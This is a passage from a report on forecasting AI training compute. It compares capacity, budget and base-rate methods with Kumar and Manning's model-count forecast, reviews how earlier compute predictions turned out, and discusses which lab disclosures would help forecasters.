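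But the biggest weakness is that capacity only shows what a lab could do. Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of 490,000 H100s by March 2026, about twice what Astra needed. Meta has since released its Muse models, and nobody outside the company knows whether any of them used the whole site.

### Following the money and the leaks

A forecaster can also start from a lab's compute budget and assume what share will go to one run. Astra's estimated cost of $1.6 billion was about 3% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. If OpenAI triples its compute spending in 2027 and gives the same share to its next record run, that run would cost $4.8 billion. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much compute, the run would use about 4.5 times Astra's compute (3 × 1.49), or 4.2e27 FLOP.

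The forecast's accuracy depends on the assumed share of spending that goes to a training run, and that share can be tiny. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that. By You's figures, the company spends almost 70 times that amount on compute and infrastructure each quarter. So a forecaster who knew Anthropic's exact budget could still overestimate the compute used in its training runs many times over.

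In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute.

Company statements can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's total computing power on the 2025 figure, and got a broadly similar number from media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. For 2027, OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than between 2023 and 2025.

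Leaks are less reliable, partly because the source may have been guessing. In an internal memo, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, over 70% of its own. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for that year was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests Anthropic may have ramped up its spending late in the year, which could reconcile the two figures. Even so, neither figure shows how much compute Anthropic would put into one model.

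### An illustration: OpenAI's next record run

The capacity and base-rate methods miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. The probabilities below illustrate how to do this, and different reasonable assumptions would change them.

The capacity method uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on 2.9 times Astra's compute, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 7.4 times. It also includes a one in four chance that OpenAI switches to 8-bit arithmetic, which would double the ratio. The base rates come from the 20 steps since GPT-3, and the last column weights the two methods equally.

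| Size of OpenAI's next record step | Capacity method | Base rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3x | 57% | 60% | 58% |
| More than 10x | 6% | 17% | 11% |
| More than 30x | under 1% | 2% | 1% |

The two methods give nearly the same chance of a threefold step, but one gives almost three times the other's chance of a tenfold step. The lower estimate is probably more accurate, because labs have made most of their large steps below the frontier, and OpenAI already holds the record.

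Astra's compute is also uncertain. If OpenAI trained it in 8-bit arithmetic, with a total nearer 1.9e27 FLOP, the central case for the next model falls to 1.4 times Astra's compute if the new run is 16-bit and stays at 2.9 times if it is 8-bit. The capacity estimate covers only a near-term run at Abilene. A large step would be more likely if OpenAI linked several sites or waited until 2028.

### Kumar and Manning's model

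Regulators often care more about how many models will pass a legal threshold than about one lab's next jump. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that number by estimating the total available compute and dividing it among models of different sizes.

Kumar and Manning's model starts with all the compute used for AI. One of their sources projected growth of 3.4-fold a year, while total training compute for the notable models in Epoch's data grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. They gave the lower rate three times as much weight and got 4.1-fold a year. They then assigned 40% of the compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, serving users and other work.

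Next, the model needs the size of the largest run. Kumar and Manning call its share of all the compute used to train that year's released models the largest model share:

largest run = total training compute × largest model share

In their data, GPT-3 used 46% of the total for 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15% of the total for 2022. Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 5e25 FLOP, which was 37% of the 2023 total of 1.35e26. When they tested the model on past years, they drew the share at random between 5% and 50%. They expected more developers to train at the largest scale in future, which would lower the share.

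The last step is to divide the total compute among models of different sizes. When models are grouped into tenfold ranges of training compute, each group has historically used about ten times as much compute in total as the group below it (the range is 8 to 12.6 times). Models within a factor of ten of the largest therefore use about 90% of the total, and the next group down about 9%. Dividing each group's compute by the typical training compute of one of its models gives the number of models in the group.

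The largest model's share of total training compute strongly affects how many models fall within a factor of ten of it. Suppose developers use 1e28 FLOP on released models in a year, and 90% of that goes to models in this range, which on average use 40% as much compute as the largest. If the largest model takes half of the total, it uses 5e27 FLOP, and there is room for only four or five models in the range. If it takes 5%, it uses 5e26 FLOP, and there is room for 45.

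Changes in the largest run's share of total training compute can also make the industry record jump, even if the total grows steadily. If the total grows 4.1-fold in a year and the share rises from 10% to 50%, the largest run grows about 20-fold. If the share instead falls from 50% to 10%, the largest run shrinks slightly.

Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 165 models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), and 81 trained with more than 1e26 FLOP (45 to 148). Their forecast was much more stable for a threshold that moves with the largest training run. They forecast that each year from 2025 to 2028, a median of 14 to 16 new models would be within a factor of ten of the largest run to date.

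The forecast's medians may be too low because Epoch's data leaves out many models that are not notable, especially smaller ones. The forecast also assumes that compute will keep spreading across model sizes as it did from 2017 to 2023. Labs could break that pattern by putting more of their compute into reinforcement learning or unreleased models.

If total training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year from its 2023 level, it would have reached 9.3e27 FLOP in 2026. By this rough check, Astra would have used 10% of the total, a plausible share that is well within Kumar and Manning's range.

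### How earlier forecasts turned out

The five forecasts below cover growth rates, costs, model counts and single runs. None has come out too low so far.

| Forecast | What it implied | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute doubles every 3.4 months, reaching about 1e33 FLOP by September 2026 | Largest known run is 9.4e26 |
| Dario Amodei, 2024 | Training runs cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | Astra cost about $1.6 billion |
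| Epoch AI, 2025 | About 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Probably far fewer with known compute |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A 1e27 run by late 2025, with data centres for a 1e28 run to follow | 9.4e26 in September 2026 |
| Vladimir Nesov, 2026 | 6e27 FLOP for a 2027 frontier model | Not yet due, but he now expects about 1.5e27 |

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or grew 11.5-fold a year, and thought the trend could continue in the short term. The forecast in the table extends this trend from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and is about a million times too high. By GPT-3's release in May 2020, it would already have been about 600 times too high. The early growth had come partly from using up slack in the available compute, which could happen only once, and AlphaGo Zero was an unusually high starting point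 for the forecast.

Amodei made his prediction in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in April 2024. He was right that spending would rise sharply, but labs divided the money among research, serving customers and many models instead of putting most of it into one training run. His figure looks more accurate as the price of buying the hardware. If each of Astra's 100,000 GPUs cost $50,000, including its share of the servers and network, the cluster cost $5 billion.

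Epoch AI's projection of 30 models has a wide range, from about 10 in a conservative scenario to 80 in an aggressive one. Only four of the record language models in the lab-by-lab tables have estimates clearly above 1e26 FLOP: GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Grok 4 and Astra. Models that set no record may also be above it. But Our World in Data found a Meta model among the seven largest estimates, and if that model is Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2e25 FLOP, at most six models with estimates can be above 1e26. Many recent models have no estimate, so the true number could be much higher, and it is too early to call the projection wrong.

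If the count of models above 1e26 FLOP does turn out low, the likely cause is that Epoch expected the largest training run to grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 3, the largest run would reach about 6e27 FLOP by January 2027, nearly seven times Astra's total. Epoch's median scenario also implies that about seven models in 2026 will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. If Astra is the largest run, a tenth is 9.4e25 FLOP, so the scenario would produce only about seven models above 1e26 FLOP in 2026, plus a few from 2025.

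In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a fictional leading lab has trained a model with 1e27 FLOP by late 2025 and is building data centres that could train one with 1e28. The largest actual run of 2025 with a public estimate was Grok 4's, at 5e26 FLOP. Even the high case for Abilene, a year later, is only 7e27. The scenario overestimated how much compute one lab would soon use for a single model, but its forecast of total capacity was more accurate and, if anything, too low. It had the world's stock of AI compute growing 2.25-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025.

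Nesov's figure of 6e27 FLOP assumes a gigawatt of chips training in 8-bit arithmetic for three months. His lower figure, from backslashN's discussion of Anthropic's disclosure, assumes 16-bit arithmetic and less hardware. Anthropic could still do a larger run. Epoch projected that Anthropic's New Carlisle site in Indiana would have the equivalent of 820,000 H100s by June 2026. At 35% utilization, a little over half of them could do 1.5e27 FLOP in 120 days.

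Most of these forecasts were wrong because they overestimated the share of money and chips that labs would put into one run. Their estimates of total money and chips were about right, or even too low. Josh You's forecast that no pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP until 2027 was far more accurate, because he also considered how many chips OpenAI could spare.

### Is 2e29 FLOP by 2030 still possible?

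In 2024, Epoch AI examined four possible limits on training compute and estimated that a training run of 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It did not predict that developers would choose to pay for such a run.

| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread across the US | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 |
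| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays in moving data between and within chips | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Power would probably run short first. Epoch considered a training run 5,000 times as large as that of Llama 3.1-405B, which needed 27 megawatts. It assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that the run would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving it at about 200 times that of Llama 3.1-405B, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have that much for all its work by the end of 2026.

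A training run of 2e29 FLOP would use 213 times as much compute as Astra. To reach that by the end of 2030, the largest training run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year, almost exactly the average pace from GPT-3 to Astra. At OpenAI's recent pace of threefold a year, it would reach about 1e29 FLOP, so the slowdown since GPT-4 hasn't ruled out 2e29.

Growth may get harder before then. If the two leading labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. They could still devote a larger share of their chips to one run, which would keep the largest training run growing for a while after growth in their total compute slowed.

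### Which disclosures would help most?

Labs would help forecasters most by disclosing the training compute of each record run, the number format used, and whether the total includes reinforcement learning. Even a rough figure helps, as when Nesov used Anthropic's upper limit to revise his estimates.

To forecast a future training run, forecasters most need to know how much of its hardware the lab plans to use, for how long, and in what number format. In the Abilene example, the highest estimate is 15 times the lowest when the range allows for 8-bit training. If OpenAI disclosed those three facts, the highest estimate would be about 1.9 times the lowest, because only the site's capacity and the utilization would remain uncertain.

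Labs inside larger companies could make forecasting easier by disclosing their total compute, as OpenAI did with its power capacity. Epoch AI can only narrow Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 to the equivalent of roughly 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, because Google divides its chips among the lab, cloud customers and other products.

Competitors could use these numbers, so labs have a reason to keep them secret. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who announced the company's upper limit, acknowledged this drawback but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. Since June, Anthropic has also proposed lowering the compute threshold for regulating large developers' models from 1e26 to 1e25 FLOP. If the law also required developers to report each model's compute, forecasters would have many of the figures that are now missing.

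McCandlish also said that many recent gains in ability came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up without much larger runs as AI takes over more of the research. So even a perfect forecast of compute would leave much of a model's ability unknown. If Kaplan also published the compute behind Anthropic's pretraining losses, outsiders could see how much loss falls as compute grows and how much it falls when compute stays the same.
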